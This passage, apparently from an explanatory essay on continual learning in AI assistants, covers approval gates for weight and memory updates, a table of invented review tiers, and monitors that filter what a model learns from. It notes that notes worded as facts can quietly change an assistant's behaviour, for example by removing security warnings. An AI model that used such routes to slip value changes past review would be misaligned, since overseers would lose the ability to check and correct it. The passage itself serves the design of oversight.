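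Dropping limits altogether would bring the larger advantage. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects companies to prefer limited, readable updates if they are good enough for most office work. In that case, an approval gate would have little downside, because readable changes are easy to check and repair. The post describes it as plausible that such updates will be good enough, and cites another LessWrong post, *Prosaic Continual Learning*, which argues that they will.

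The post quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who has a different view about the hardest work. He defines open-ended continual learning as what people have done since prehistory, inventing new fields and building further fields on them without outside help. Byrnes believes that language models can't do this at all. If they can, he argues, they would at least have to keep changing their weights. Models struggle with large amounts of interconnected material unlike anything in their initial training, and the context window would otherwise have to hold centuries of it.

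The two views are compatible. An assistant that learns a company's habits from notes does not need to found new sciences, and Byrnes's claim concerns systems that would. His conditional claim rests mostly on how models handle unfamiliar material, and better memory systems could weaken it. But if he is right, the strongest reason to drop the limits will come from research such as the search for cancer treatments, which has large benefits and involves few customers.

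According to the post, it is therefore plausible that companies will keep agents with unlimited weight updates mostly for internal use, with access for a few trusted partners. The public would get frequent snapshots, released only as fast as the company could test them. This would protect ordinary users but leave the least-checked systems working inside the companies, unless updates for internal use must also pass review. The post leaves open whether internal or public systems will create more of the risk. Its forecast assumes that open-source rivals put no pressure on companies and that no regulator objects to a wide gap between internal and public systems.

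### Matching the gate to the change

A single gate for everything makes harmless changes wait as long as dangerous ones. Most of the cost of delay comes from facts that change quickly, and most of the danger from changes that can move the model's values, so the developer can treat them differently:

| Change (invented example) | Can it move values? | Gate | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| New documentation from a library's publisher | Rarely | Automatic check of the source and a few test tasks | Same day |
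| A filter against a known attack | It can cause too many refusals | Fast path, then the next full review | Half a day |
| One customer's add-on weights | Yes, for that customer | Tests and passing scores that reviewers set in advance | One day |
| Main weights | Yes, for everyone | Weekly batch, full review and staged release | Ten days on average |
| Reward settings | Yes, through all later learning | Full review before the learning copy trains on them | Three days, then the wait for main weights |

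Yandex's system uses this split: its large model changes slowly while fresh information arrives by a quicker route. The system kept 72 to 80% of the gain from a model that read the whole history every time, a model that would have been too slow to use. Because the stored summaries would be about two days old in use, Ovchinnikov and colleagues left the last two days out of the history that the large model read in training. The invented developer could similarly train the assistant on tasks where it has to rely on documentation newer than its weights.

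The weekly review would also find fewer faults to send back if the system never learned from outputs a monitor had rejected. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a learning method that works this way and, according to the paper, causes no large loss of capability.

The lighter review for facts needs a strict definition of a fact. "Version 4 removed this function" qualifies because software can check it against the publisher's notes. "This customer doesn't need security warnings" is worded like a fact but is really an instruction about how the assistant should behave. Even accurate notes from harmless tasks have made agents refuse less often, so the developer should limit the lighter review to facts from outside sources that can be checked, and should still run the refusal tests each week with the new facts loaded.
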